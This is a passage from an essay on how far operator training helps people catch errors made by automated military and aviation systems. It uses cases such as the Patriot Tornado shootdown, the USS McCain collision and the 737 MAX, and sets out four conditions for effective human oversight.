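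Practice at the console would have done little to help the crew spot this error. But restarting the computer reset it, so a rule to restart every few hours could have kept the battery working. The Army had warned users about very long running times but had not told them how long was too long. Specialists had already developed a software correction, but Ding explains that they had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

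A better display still helps only if its user understands it. Ding recounts a *Newsweek* report that one of the *Vincennes*'s tactical officers was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a fellow officer, used his screen to hold sticky notes. If that is true, an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have made no difference to him.

Trained users can also find faults that developers have missed. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a US Air Force software unit called Kessel Run supported a tool for scheduling flights. The tool began to fail as the number of flights grew, and the developers used feedback from its users to make several corrections within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission. A scheduling tool is also easier to change safely than a weapon. But the *McCain*'s crews had found faults too, and had settled for disabling the touch screen.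 Their knowledge could have improved the design if the Navy had asked for it before the collision.

### Four conditions for training to help

An operator can correct a system's mistake only if they have enough time, some independent evidence, a workable way to intervene and the authority to use it. Training can help operators use these better, but it usually cannot supply them.

Training cannot always make up for a lack of time. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds before a missile would hit, but needs 10 to notice a track, 40 to get an answer from another unit, 15 to decide and 5 to act. Practice might cut that total of 70 seconds by 10, which would be just enough. But if the other unit takes a minute to answer, no amount of practice by this crew will help.

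People also check less when they are short of time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, put finishing a task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. But they checked more carefully when the stakes were high, so quick approval did not always mean blind trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. A commander who sees either pattern should look at the workload before ordering more training.

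Training cannot make up for a lack of independent evidence. To catch a system's error, an operator needs a source without the same error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts had always failed to question their sources, but that AI made it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. An analyst who has learned to be sceptical still needs access to the original data.

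The operator must be able to stop or correct the system under the conditions in which it fails. The 737 MAX's manual trim wheel was a poor safeguard if pilots could not turn it at high speed. Testers should therefore have ordinary operators try each intervention while other alarms are sounding.

Even well-trained operators need permission to intervene and reason to believe their superiors will accept an honest mistake. They should also have no personal interest in approving the system's output, which is why *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends separating the person who oversees an AI from anyone who benefits when its output is approved.

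The conditions help to show where better preparation might have made a difference.

| | Time | Independent evidence | Intervention | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Very little | Hold fire | Yes |
| *McCain*, 2017 | About three minutes | Displays showed which station was steering | Take the steering back | Yes |
| Ethiopian 737 MAX, 2019 | About six minutes | Other instruments | Manual wheel, hard to turn at high speed | Yes |
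| Minab school, 2026 | Probably weeks, as a fixed site | Satellite images | Remove it from the target list | Unclear |

The *McCain*'s crew had the most to gain from ordinary training on the equipment. The benefit is less clear in the Tornado case, because training could have made the Patriot crew more willing to wait but could not have given them the wider picture of the airspace.

Improving the conditions also makes training more valuable. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes, and all four conditions hold for 30 of them. The table uses invented figures to show how many mistakes operators would catch before and after training, both in this case and if better data and more time raised the 30 to 60.

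| | Conditions hold for 30 mistakes | Conditions hold for 60 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Operators catch 40% of those mistakes | 12 | 24 |
| Operators catch 80% of those mistakes | 24 | 48 |

Training lets operators correct 12 more mistakes in the original system and 24 more in the improved one. But even perfect operators would fail to correct 70 of the 100 mistakes in the original system, because they would have no real chance to do so.

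When operators cannot intervene during an attack, the commanders and planners who set the system's limits beforehand need the most training, because they make the last decisions that can change what happens. They also need the authority to leave the system switched off.
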